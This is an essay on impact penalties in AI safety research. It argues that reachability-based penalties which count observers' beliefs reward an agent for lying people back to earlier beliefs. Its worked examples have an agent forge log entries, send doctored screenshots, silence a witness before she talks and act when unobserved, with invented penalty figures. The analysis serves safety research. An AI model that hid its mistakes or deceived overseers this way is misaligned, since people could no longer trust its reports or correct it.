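# Restoring Observers' Earlier Beliefs as an Incentive to Manipulate

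## How penalties on unreachable states work, and how beliefs enter them

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's task reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Several such penalties grow as earlier states of the world become harder for the agent to reach. Most of this research deals with changes to physical objects such as vases, boxes and doors. A designer might reasonably want the penalty to cover people's beliefs as well, but then an agent that has changed someone's mind can reduce its penalty by changing it back, and persuasion or deception may be the easiest way to do so.

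Suppose a company has a software agent reorganise its file server. Halfway through, the agent puts the salary records in a folder open to all staff, then moves them back ten minutes later. The administrator notices. Every file is back in its original place, so apart from any logs, the only difference from the starting state is her true belief that the records were exposed. If her belief counts as part of the state, the agent is still penalised for it. A message telling her it was a false alarm would, if she believed it, reduce the penalty to zero and stop her from checking who had opened the folder. Whether the agent gains by sending that message depends on how its designers wrote the penalty.

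### The penalised reward

Researchers usually describe these penalties in the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. An action is anything the agent can do in a state, and a policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. After every action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and it looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

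The trouble is that the reward covers only what the designer thought to write down. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly with a vase on the shortest path. If speed is all that earns reward, breaking the vase is the best plan. Their remedy is to compare the state after each action with some other state, the baseline, and to charge for the difference:

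r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The deviation measure d gives the difference between the next state, sₜ₊₁, and the baseline state for the same moment, s′ₜ₊₁, as a number, and β sets the weight of this penalty. With a sensible β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour loses it little reward, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

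Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used an earlier version of this form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, where they wrote the agent's utility as U = u − μR. Here u is the goal, R is the penalty and μ plays the role of β. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the agent could easily get close to, since otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

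Choosing the size of the penalty is a separate problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider starting with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does its job. They doubt that there is always a range of penalties that keeps the agent both safe and useful, or that people would reliably know when they had left that range. People would find this much harder to judge if the agent managed their beliefs while they lowered the penalty.

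### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues set out three candidates for the baseline. The starting-state baseline is the state the agent began in. The inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had skipped only its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this third baseline.

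Penalizing an agent for every departure from the starting state can give it an incentive to interfere, which means preventing or reversing changes it did not cause in order to lower the penalty. For example, such an agent has a reason to take food away from a diner, because eaten food is a departure from the starting state. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives an exact test for this incentive. The task reward is set to zero, so that only the term for side effects remains. If any policy then scores better than the baseline policy (typically, doing nothing), the agent has an incentive to interfere.

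The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the diner would have eaten anyway, but it creates an incentive to offset, which means undoing an effect to lower the penalty, whether or not undoing it is desirable. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would be gone, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and then throws the vase away.

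Some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens a door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over. Krakovna and colleagues use this case in the 2020 paper to argue for a baseline that runs from the beginning of the episode. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when it happens, which removes the agent's reason to destroy the rescued vase but also its reason to close the door.

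It also needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it shatters, the baseline already includes the breakage. Designers therefore compare a forecast in which the agent acts now and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from now on. This correction matters more for beliefs than for vases because effects on beliefs are usually delayed. For example, a misleading report doesn't change anyone's mind until someone reads it.

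All of this assumes that doing nothing is a harmless default, and sometimes it isn't. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### What counts as far away

With the baseline fixed, the designer still has to choose d. The measures that matter here rest on reachability, which is how surely and how quickly the agent could get from one state to another if it tried:

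R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is the reachability discount, a factor of at most 1 that applies once per step. The reachability R assumes the agent follows the best policy for getting to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, lower for every step of delay, and 0 if the agent can never reach y. With γ at 0.99, one of the values that Krakovna and colleagues tried, a state that the agent is certain to reach in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at exactly 1, delay has no effect, and R is the probability of ever reaching y.

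The simplest deviation measure is unreachability:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The agent pays for how hard it would be to get from the present state s to the baseline s′. This has a crude flaw. Once the baseline is out of reach the charge is at its maximum, so an agent that has irreversibly broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free. Relative reachability corrects it:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

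The penalty is the average, over every state x in the set S of all states, of how much harder x is to reach from the current state than it would have been from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero. Under this measure, breaking more vases means losing more states, which raises the penalty.

A related measure, attainable utility, tracks how much reward the agent could get under each of a set of other reward functions, rather than which states it can reach. Turner and colleagues penalize both increases and decreases. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends this measure to settings where the agent sees only part of the state and sends messages to a person, which is close to the situation on the file server.

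Today's commercial agents don't run these formulas. Relative reachability in its exact form compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable beyond small grid environments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers working on agents built on language models have mostly checked for harmful or irreversible effects during evaluation, and that runtime guards are another approach. The formulas matter because they state precisely an idea that many looser schemes share, that a change should be penalized less if the agent can undo it.

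### Adding an observer

We can include beliefs without changing anything else in the formulas by writing the state as a pair, s = (w, b), where w describes the physical and digital world and b describes what an observer believes. An observer is a person whose beliefs are part of the state and who may see what the agent does.

On the file server, the agent begins in (w₀, b₀) and ends in (w₀, b₁), with the files back in place and the administrator aware of the exposure. With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability as the measure and γ below 1, the agent can return to the baseline by sending her one convincing message. It therefore incurs a small penalty at every step until it sends the message, and none once she believes it. This is offsetting directed at a person, and returning her belief to what it was before the agent acted counts as restoration whether or not the belief is true.

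The formula has no term for whether a belief is true. The old belief b₀ is privileged only because the administrator held it first, or because she would have held it had the agent done nothing. The formula also has no term for how the agent brings her to that belief. The agent can show her a log or tell her a lie, and it does best with whichever gets her to b₀ sooner and more surely. In this case a genuine log would only confirm her worry.

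Because reachability depends on the agent's own abilities, a better persuader is penalized less for changing someone's mind, since it could more easily restore the old belief. With the starting-state baseline, the agent can also benefit from undoing changes that others cause. If a colleague tells the administrator something new and true, the agent is penalized for the change in her beliefs and can reduce the penalty by talking her out of it.

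Extending the penalties from objects to minds is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on small grids with objects such as a box and a conveyor belt, and none of the states included a belief.

### Why count beliefs at all

A designer could avoid the problem by leaving b out. The case against doing so comes mainly from *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023). An epistemic side effect is a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that was not part of the agent's objective. The paper describes three kinds.

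The first is false belief. An agent can cause it by saying something untrue, acting in a way that onlookers misread, or changing the world without someone's knowledge. For example, one person eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and another still expects to have it after dinner. The second is ignorance, as when a robot moves things to places their owner doesn't know about. The third is true belief that leads to harm. For example, Bob thinks the mall is closed until his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and catches the disease that is spreading there.

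People act on what they believe, so effects on their beliefs can matter as much as broken objects. Klassen and colleagues mention a driver who does not know that a cyclist is there, and a false belief in a military setting that leads to a catastrophic decision. An agent penalized only for physical changes could cause either without being penalized for its effect on beliefs. In an earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), the same researchers also class deception by an AI system as an epistemic side effect, unless deceiving was part of its objective.

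The cake example shows why simply adding b may not do what the designer wanted. Klassen and colleagues treat knowledge as true belief, so a person can lose knowledge without any of her beliefs changing. Eating the cake in secret changes w but not b. A penalty that depended only on b would therefore penalize owning up but not the concealment. They make a similar point about a 2020 proposal by Wang and colleagues, which had no safety purpose and included a reward for keeping a person's belief stable. A stable belief, they note, may be the wrong thing to want if the world is changing.

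Their own method instead rewards a robot according to how well a person can do afterwards, and they tried it in a simulated kitchen. It doesn't directly penalize the robot for causing a false belief, and they name an explicit model of people's beliefs as a challenge for future work. So they supply the reasons for putting b into the state, but the reachability penalty comes from elsewhere.

Work on current agents gives the same reasons in more practical terms. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) defines an epistemic AI agent partly as one that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it, and lists persuasive manipulation of individuals among the dangers. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify AI agents' tool calls by whether anyone can reverse them. For exact restoration, they require a full record of the earlier state, an agent with the authority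 to write it back, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. They put sending content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the readers still know what it contained. A reachability penalty instead treats the readers' knowledge as one more thing the agent might be able to reverse.

Klassen and colleagues concede in the workshop paper that systems which take people's mental states into account and try to steer them could become oppressive. Their example is a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting the reader.

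### The agent has to guess

So far b has stood in the formula as if the agent could read it off. It can't. Klassen and colleagues call beliefs "largely unobservable", and think this may make epistemic side effects harder to avoid than physical ones. (An agent's own beliefs are another matter. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses "epistemic state" for the context and beliefs of a language-model agent, which its operators can always roll back by cutting the context short. No such operation exists for the administrator.)

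The agent therefore estimates the observer's beliefs from what the observer has seen, said and done. Language models may help with this. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that a linear readout of a model's internal activity could recover what different agents believe, and that altering this activity changed the model's performance on tests of reasoning about other minds. This is evidence that such models represent beliefs to some extent, but it is far from showing that an agent could track a real person's beliefs through a working week. As Klassen and colleagues note, people forget, hold conflicting beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions. Standard logical models of belief don't allow for any of this.

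The agent's estimate affects its incentive because the estimate determines the penalty. Naiff and Goel observe that any agent computes impact from its own imperfect model of the world, and so has a reason to alter the model instead of the world. A milder version of this problem arises with beliefs, where the estimate can be wrong without any tampering. If an administrator replies "fine, thanks" and then quietly checks the logs, the agent may estimate that the administrator's beliefs have returned to b₀.

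## Early thought experiments in which low impact meant that nobody noticed

The worry that an agent might keep its impact low by managing what people notice is older than the reachability formulas. It goes back to informal arguments about very capable AI systems, which were mostly attempts to find out whether anyone could define "low impact" at all. Only some of these arguments are about beliefs; the others are about conduct or physical traces, and applying them to beliefs takes a further step.

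### Pink cars

*Low impact*, an article by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out several examples that later writers reused. It was published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, probably around 2016, since he published a companion page on the same imaginary task, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, in March of that year.

The task is to paint all cars pink with as few other effects as possible, and the agent is an AGI, a hypothetical AI system with general abilities. Yudkowsky picks a null action, in which the agent does nothing, and penalizes every other policy in proportion to

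E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖ ]

Here (o | π₀) is the outcome if the agent does nothing, (o | πₖ) is the outcome of the policy it is considering, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The formula uses an inaction baseline, with a general-purpose distance instead of reachability.

He then asks how an agent could keep its impact small and still do its job. It could edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. It could obscure people's vision so that they don't notice their cars are pink. If its task were to cure cancer, it could kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

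In the example of the programmers, their beliefs matter only because they affect what the programmers do, which is part of the outcome. The example of the cars is about beliefs, but the agent stops a belief from forming and never has to reverse one. Both examples assume powers that no existing system has, and Arbital lists editing brains among the options an agent might gain only as it became more capable. A designer could therefore test a weaker agent, find it harmless and discover the danger only later. I don't think the argument depends on editing brains, though, because an agent that can talk to the car's owner has an easier way to change what he believes.

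### Which consequences to allow

Yudkowsky argues that exempting everything that follows from finishing the task would allow too much. The exemption would keep the agent from being penalized when people notice their pink cars, which they presumably want to see. But if the agent painted the cars with self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption would also cover the machines' spread. We could exempt only the consequences we are happy with, but then we would have to sort good consequences from bad ones, which a low-impact rule was meant to make unnecessary.

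He tries out a rule that avoids such judgements. Most ways of painting a car result in people seeing the new colour, and only a few result in a plague of nanomachines, so perhaps the agent should be free to cause whatever the task typically causes. His own counterexample is an agent that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. We would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, whatever the typical amount.

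Such an exemption would do little for the file server's administrator. It covers knowledge of what the agent was asked to do, but her belief that the salary records were exposed comes from the agent's mistake, not from the task. The agent has more reason to hide its mistakes than to hide what it was asked to do.

Arbital also considers letting the operators decide, either by listing the consequences they allow or by approving the largest ones case by case. This gives the agent a reason to influence what they approve. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, a commenter suggested that the agent should instead predict which changes people would call problematic if someone asked them. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check enough of the predictions. He imagined ten checkers who each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, 440 in total. They would miss a catastrophic action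 that the agent ranked as the thousandth most worrying.

The commenter's proposal deals with the pink cars as Yudkowsky described them, because nobody would agree to have their vision obscured. But it depends on how the agent describes its plan. An agent could make a plan to "make the administrator believe something false" sound harmless by describing it as "reassure the administrator." The commenter was aware of a related danger, that a smarter agent's plans might be partly optimized to look low-impact.

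Armstrong (of Armstrong and Levinstein) found the same difficulty in a physical example. In *Reversible changes* (2019), a robot can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a shallow pool. If we care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. Undoing it is hard if someone has balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, and impossible if the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died. Krakovna, commenting on the post, agreed that a measure with no information about human preferences can't distinguish these cases. She thought designers could supply some of that information by giving certain states more weight, without specifying human values in full, and Armstrong accepted this.

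He doesn't discuss beliefs, but if the robot refilled the bucket from the pool and the widow never found out, she would be in the same position as the person whose cake was eaten in secret.

### An AI that leaves no trace

Yudkowsky was partly responding to suggestions by Armstrong, which he says people had mostly shot down. Armstrong and Levinstein developed a set of these suggestions in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They compare the actual world with one in which the AI never started. To make the second world possible, they have the start signal pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

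They also put the AI in a sealed box "to prevent us from seeing that the AI is active", while the penalty is supposed to restrain it. If people could see that the AI was running, their knowledge would make the two worlds different before it had done anything.

Their first way of measuring the difference is coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of variables. The list would have millions or billions of entries, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest gap in probability that the AI's presence makes for any combination of values:

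R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one such combination, and R here is the penalty, not reachability. They hope that with so many variables, no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set the variables to whatever it liked, so the measure has to stop the AI before then.

None of the named variables is a belief, but share prices depend on what traders believe. An AI that had frightened traders could return closing prices to what they would otherwise have been by calming the traders, whether or not they had good reason to be calm.

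Their second proposal is undetectability. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Leaving out the background information, which is the same on both sides, the formula is

R = E′[ |P(g | X) − P(g | ¬X)| ]

Here g is the state of the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. P is the judgement of an ideal investigator who can see all of it, and E′ is the AI's estimate of that judgement. The penalty is zero if the future is equally likely whether or not the AI ever started.

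Armstrong and Levinstein realise that an investigator who sees everything might always find the AI out. They therefore offer a version in which the investigator sees a random sample of the evidence, and the sample grows until it favours one answer by more than ten to one. The size of the sample shows how well hidden the AI is. (As they print it, this number goes up as the AI becomes harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty.)

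Concealment could help an AI satisfy this, because people who know about an event spread evidence of it. Fooling them isn't enough, since the investigator isn't one of them and might find the lie itself. But if the administrator knows about the exposure, she writes an incident report, changes the access rules and tells the story at her next job. A false reassurance in the first ten minutes prevents all of these and leaves one trace. Suppose, for simplicity, that any single trace gives the AI away and that an even chance of finding one counts as detection. The investigator then needs to see about 0.7% of the evidence if a hundred traces are scattered through it, but half if there is only one.

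So a lie scores better under the measure than the truth whenever the lie leaves fewer traces. An AI that did very little also scores well, as intended, and it would be very hard to hide something as large as a seizure of power from an ideal investigator. The measure is weakest for small incidents that become large because people talk about them.

The paper warns that the mere fact that the AI had done something might be reported and discussed until it affected economic policy or the future of AI. In that case, no setting of the penalty would be safe, since the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact. The paper thus explicitly counts people's knowledge of an AI as impact, but it presents this as an obstacle to getting useful work done, not as a motive for the AI to deceive anyone.

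They get around the obstacle by exempting the AI's message to its users. The comparison is now between two worlds with the same message, one where the AI wrote it and one where a random generator produced it. Whatever people do because they read the message happens in both worlds, so persuading them doesn't count as impact. They warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous. I think the AI could also use it to cover up other things. If the AI has made a noise in the basement, a message that stops anyone from investigating makes the two worlds more alike.

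In another version, a person or a chatbot in the box answers if the AI fails to start. A sensible answer then no longer reveals that the AI is running, but the AI has a reason to imitate its stand-in perfectly.

The paper's list of known issues covers an AI that alters its own probability estimates, the instability of goals of this kind, and the combined effect of many low-impact AIs. It does not address concealment. The closest it comes is a general warning that the AI may think of a loophole that we cannot.

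### Controlling people or working through them

People react to what an agent does, and a designer has to decide whether to penalize the agent for their reactions. If the agent is penalized, it has a reason to control how people react, and researchers call this kind of interference clinginess. If it isn't, it can get people to do things it would be penalized for doing itself. This dilemma came up in discussions of impact measures in 2018, and Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* has an example of each problem.

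In one thought experiment, a system takes one task a day from a supervisor. One evening it predicts that tomorrow's task will probably be something drastic, like starting a new ice age. It can wait, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch. In another, a system could score highest by having nanobots eat the world, but would score almost as well by making a tasty sandwich. If it isn't penalized for what people do, it might talk them into building the nanobots.

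Filan thought that an agent using any published method would make the sandwich, but that every method in its default form would fail the supervisor test. When a commenter asked whether a stepwise inaction baseline would pass it, he argued that it wouldn't, then withdrew the argument. An inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to offset people's reactions, whereas a stepwise baseline may lower the penalty for working through people.

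Penalizing an agent for people's reactions may be less dangerous than it sounds. Freezing everyone in place would itself be an enormous effect, so an agent penalized for its influence on people might leave them alone. I find this convincing for coercion but much less so for lies, because a lie can be a very small intervention that prevents a very large reaction.

Neither of Filan's examples has to involve beliefs, since threats or bribes would work too. The examples are relevant to restoring observers' earlier beliefs only because talking is usually the easiest way to change what someone does.

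### The nearest statements of the argument

Filan's version of the pink car is more explicit. The owner sees that the system has painted the car pink and posts the news on an imaginary social network, which changes many people's mental states "in ways that are hard to reverse". Filan wants the system to do nothing after painting the car, rather than trick the owner into not realising that the colour has changed. He says that a measure will fail this test if it has the system complete its task and otherwise make the world as similar as possible to the starting state, or to a world in which the system was never active.

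A later exchange about attainable utility took place under *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), a post by TurnTrout, the online name of the Turner who introduced the stepwise baseline. A commenter, johnswentworth, asked whether an agent should preserve how well people can really do or how well they expect to do. He wrote that preserving their expectations "leads directly to deceit", because an option that merely makes someone think things are going well would count as good. TurnTrout agreed and added the case of a person who is about to drive off a cliff. If she keeps thinking, she will realise it and her expectations will fall, so the agent distracts her. He said that his method penalizes the agent for seriously reducing people's power to get what they want, and that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

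The agent gets to both the driver and the owner of the pink car before they know. None of these texts describes an agent that talks someone out of a belief she already holds. Yudkowsky's edited programmers come closest, since they may have seen the agent at work before they were edited, but he describes the result only in terms of what they do. Under a penalty that compares beliefs with a baseline, preventing a belief differs from reversing one mainly in timing. An agent that prevents a belief is never penalized for it, while an agent that reverses one is penalized until it succeeds. Reversing a belief may also be harder, because the person has already seen the evidence. The administrator, for example, has seen the salary records in the open folder.

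## When returning an observer to an earlier belief lowers the penalty

How much an agent can gain by restoring an observer's earlier belief depends on the discount and baseline its designers set, and on how much time it has left. The early thought experiments gave no figures for these, so the illustration below uses invented ones.

An office agent processing expense claims opens a personnel file it does not need, then closes it. Ana sees the file open on a shared screen. The agent would need five steps of lying to convince her that this never happened, such as telling her she saw a different document and sending her a doctored screenshot. The lie is certain to work, nothing else would change her mind, and the agent has 20 steps left. The discount is 0.9 and β, the weight of the penalty, is 1. Ana did not believe at the start that the agent had opened the file, and she would not believe it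 now if the agent had done nothing, so the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same figures.

### What the lie saves

If the agent leaves Ana alone, it stays five steps away from the baseline. Under unreachability it therefore pays

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

at every step, which comes to 8.19 over 20 steps (before rounding, the figure is 0.4095). If it starts lying at once, it is four steps away after its first message, then three, and so on. It pays

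(1 − 0.9⁴) + (1 − 0.9³) + (1 − 0.9²) + (1 − 0.9) + 0 = 0.34 + 0.27 + 0.19 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.90

and nothing for the other 15 steps, because Ana is back at her old belief. The lie saves it 7.29.

An agent that plans ahead can take this into account before it opens the file. If Ana sees the file, the penalty will be 8.19 if the agent expects not to lie to her afterwards, but only 0.90 if it expects to lie. An agent that expects to lie is therefore much less deterred from opening the file. Raising β makes the agent more careful about being caught, but it also proportionally increases the amount by which a lie reduces the penalty.

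An agent isn't processing expense claims while it lies to Ana, so it may give up task reward. The lie is no longer worthwhile if the agent gives up more than 7.29 in task reward, or 1.46 for each of the five steps. If each step of work earns a reward of 1, the agent gains by lying only when it has at least 15 steps left. If it has finished its work, or can write to Ana while the claims run in the background, it gives up nothing, and any β above zero makes the lie worthwhile.

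Real lies can fail, so suppose the agent gets only one attempt, which takes five steps and has a 60% chance of success, and Ana will never believe the story if it fails. Failure would leave the agent with the maximum penalty of 1 at every step from then on, but the attempt still lowers the expected penalty by 0.6 × 7.29 = 4.37.

### Averaging over several beliefs

Under relative reachability, the agent pays for the average loss of reachability over all the states that the designer counts. Suppose there are just two of these: Ana believes that nothing happened, or she believes that the agent opened the file. From the baseline, the agent would already be at the old belief, with a reachability of 1. Now that she has seen the file, the figure is 0.59, a loss of 0.41. The new belief has become easier to reach, which counts as zero. The penalty is

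(0.41 + 0) / 2 = 0.205

per step, or 4.10 over the 20 steps. Lying costs 0.45 in all, provided that confessing to Ana halfway through the lie would be no harder than telling her would have been at the start. The saving is 3.64, and lying stops paying when each of the five steps would have earned more than 0.73.

Counting more beliefs can reduce the penalty. If the designer counts ten and only the old one has become harder to reach, the penalty is 0.041 per step. But this also weakens the penalty for the agent's other effects on Ana's beliefs, so the designer would probably raise β to compensate, which would also increase the penalty the agent avoids by lying.

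Some versions penalize gains in reachability as well as losses. If the agent had done nothing, it could still have made Ana believe that it had opened the file, say by telling her so in one step, which is a reachability of 0.9. She now believes it, so the reachability is 1, a gain of 0.1. Counting both changes, the penalty is (0.41 + 0.10) / 2, or about 0.255 per step, so the agent has a stronger reason to lie than when only losses counted.

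### Without a discount

Not every reachability penalty rewards an agent for restoring an earlier belief. Krakovna pointed out in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that breaking a vase the agent could repair makes the intact vase less reachable only if there is a discount.

Ana's old belief is like the repairable vase. If the lie is certain to work and delay costs nothing, the old belief counts as fully reachable from the moment she sees the file. The penalty is zero before the agent has written a word to her, so lying can't lower it. The agent gets credit for a lie it could tell, whether or not it tells it. All that the lie adds is to remove the delay, and the discount determines what that is worth:

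| Discount | Total penalty if the agent leaves Ana alone | Total penalty if it lies | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.38 | 3.06 | 16.31 |
| 0.9 | 8.19 | 0.90 | 7.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An uncertain lie earns nothing either. Take the single attempt with a 60% chance again, this time with no discount. Before the attempt, the old belief has a reachability of 0.6, so the agent pays 0.4 per step. Afterwards it pays 0 if Ana believed the lie and 1 if she didn't. On average that is

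0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

which is exactly what it was paying before.

This holds for more than one-off attempts. Krakovna and colleagues give a recursive form of reachability, in which the reachability of a state from here is the discount times the best average reachability that any single action leads to:

R(x; y) = γ · max over actions of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. When γ is 1, no action can raise the average. So as long as the baseline stays fixed, the agent can't expect to lower an undiscounted unreachability penalty, only to keep it from rising.

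Their experiments with a vase on a conveyor belt fit this. Episodes lasted 20 steps, the agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the vase would have broken under the inaction baseline. With a discount of 0.99, agents under both reachability penalties took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each penalty. Smaller values probably didn't help because the agent had nothing else to do once it had its reward. With no discount, and with only losses of reachability counting, the agent left the vase safely off the belt. It could have put the vase back at any time, so it had no penalty to reduce.

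When the penalty also counted gains in reachability, the agent put the vase back on the belt even without a discount. The same could happen with Ana. Suppose she would believe that the agent opened the file only if she saw it happen, and the agent loses access to personnel files that evening. If the agent had done nothing, by the next day it would have had no way to make her believe this. Her belief therefore counts as a gain in reachability, and the agent is penalized until it talks her out of it.

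### When the belief is about to spread

An agent that does not discount future rewards still has a reason to lie if its chance of succeeding is shrinking. Suppose Ana is about to tell two colleagues at lunch what she saw. After lunch, the state to be restored includes their beliefs too. If the agent has one attempt with each person, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of restoring every belief falls from 60% before lunch to 0.6³, or about 22%, afterward.

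If the agent lies to Ana before lunch, its expected penalty is 0.4 per step, or 8.0 over 20 steps. If it waits until after lunch, the expected penalty is 0.78 per step, or 15.7 over the same period. Lying early prevents an increase of 7.7, though it doesn't lower the penalty below its present level. The assumption of independence probably overstates the agent's chances after lunch, because three people are harder to persuade when they compare notes. That would give the agent an even stronger incentive to lie to Ana before lunch.

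The discount adds to this pressure. With a discount of 0.9, if the agent lied for five steps per person, one person after another, it would be 15 steps from the baseline after lunch instead of five, and the penalty per step would rise from 0.41 to 0.79.

The agent doesn't have to lie to avoid the penalty. It could stop Ana from telling others by asking her to treat the matter as confidential, or by booking her into a meeting over lunch. If there is no discount and a lie is certain to work as long as nobody else knows, silencing her is as good as deceiving her, because the penalty stays at zero while the old belief can still be restored.

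If Ana tells the news to a journalist whom the agent can't contact, the agent can never return to the state in which nobody knows. Unreachability goes to 1 and stays there, so the agent gains nothing by lying to Ana afterwards. It has the most reason to lie to her just before she tells the journalist.

### Holding the means to persuade

With a discount, gaining a better way to persuade an observer lowers the penalty even before the agent uses it. Suppose an administrator gives the agent write access to the log of who opened which file. The agent could then convince Ana in two steps instead of five by showing her a forged entry. The penalty per step immediately falls from 0.41 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, although Ana's beliefs have not changed.

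The agent can also go after such means itself. Suppose that the first three of its five steps are preparation, in which it obtains write access, forges the entry and finds out how much Ana remembers, and that it would speak to her only in the last two. If it prepares and then stops, it pays

0.34 + 0.27 + 18 × 0.19 = 4.03

over the 20 steps. That is 4.16 less than if it had done nothing, and more than half of what it would have saved by carrying the lie through. An agent that had strong reasons not to deceive Ana, perhaps because its designers punish false statements, would still gain by making sure that it could. The forged entry might also come in useful with the next witness.

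In Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, which deals with a related penalty, a second robot commits to moving the agent to a particular button within two turns if the agent ever asks. The agent never asks, but being able to ask helps control the penalty. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that gaining power is enough to defeat reachability penalties, since a powerful agent can have a large impact and still reach what it could reach before. They also mention that an agent could get round limits on its own power by convincing a person to do what it wants. Being good at persuasion would therefore help an agent both defeat a reachability penalty and get round limits on its power.

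### What the baseline does to the incentive

The starting-state and inaction baselines agree in the file example. They differ when Ana learns something unrelated to the agent, for example when her manager tells her that the department is moving to another building. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by convincing her that the move has been cancelled.

Krakovna and colleagues found a physical version of this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal square, which it could do just as quickly without touching the dish. Under relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, it pushed the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Agents with no impact penalty mostly left the dish alone. Naiff and Goel excluded this baseline because of such interference.

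With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to deny the move, since Ana would have heard about it anyway. It is penalized only for what she learned through the agent, which includes the file but also anything the agent told her on purpose. Suppose its task is to warn her that her security badge expires on Friday. It receives its reward for the warning, and from then on it is penalized at every step because she knows something she otherwise wouldn't. It can end the penalty by persuading her that the badge won't expire after all, just as the agent in the experiment put the vase back on the belt.

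In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans think offsetting is undesirable when the agent undoes a consequence of completing its task, such as the vase being intact, and desirable when it undoes something it did only as a step toward completing the task, such as opening a door. Krakovna makes nearly the same distinction in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), posted under the name Vika, asking whether the effect is part of the task objective.

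This rule gives the right answer for the badge, because the point of the task is for Ana to know about it. It gives the wrong answer for the personnel file. Ana's knowledge that the agent opened the file isn't part of processing expense claims, so under this rule the agent should undo it, just as it should close the open door. The rule seems to work for doors because closing one usually harms nobody, but undoing Ana's belief leaves her wrong about something she may need to know.

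Reversing a change can also do harm when people have already acted on it. Naiff and Goel give this as a reason to worry more about undoing old effects than recent ones. If Ana has asked for an investigation, talking her out of her belief means she has accused the agent of something she no longer thinks happened. An inaction baseline doesn't account for this harm.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.41 once, when Ana sees the file. Lying to her afterwards would not reduce that penalty, and changing her mind again would add another.

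The agent still does better if the observer never sees the file, so it can wait until she has left her desk or stop sharing its screen first. With β at 1, this lowers its penalty by only 0.41, compared with 8.19 under the other baselines if it would have left her alone. But a designer who wanted the stepwise penalty to deter the agent as strongly as before would have to set β to 20, and being unseen would then lower the penalty by 8.19 again.

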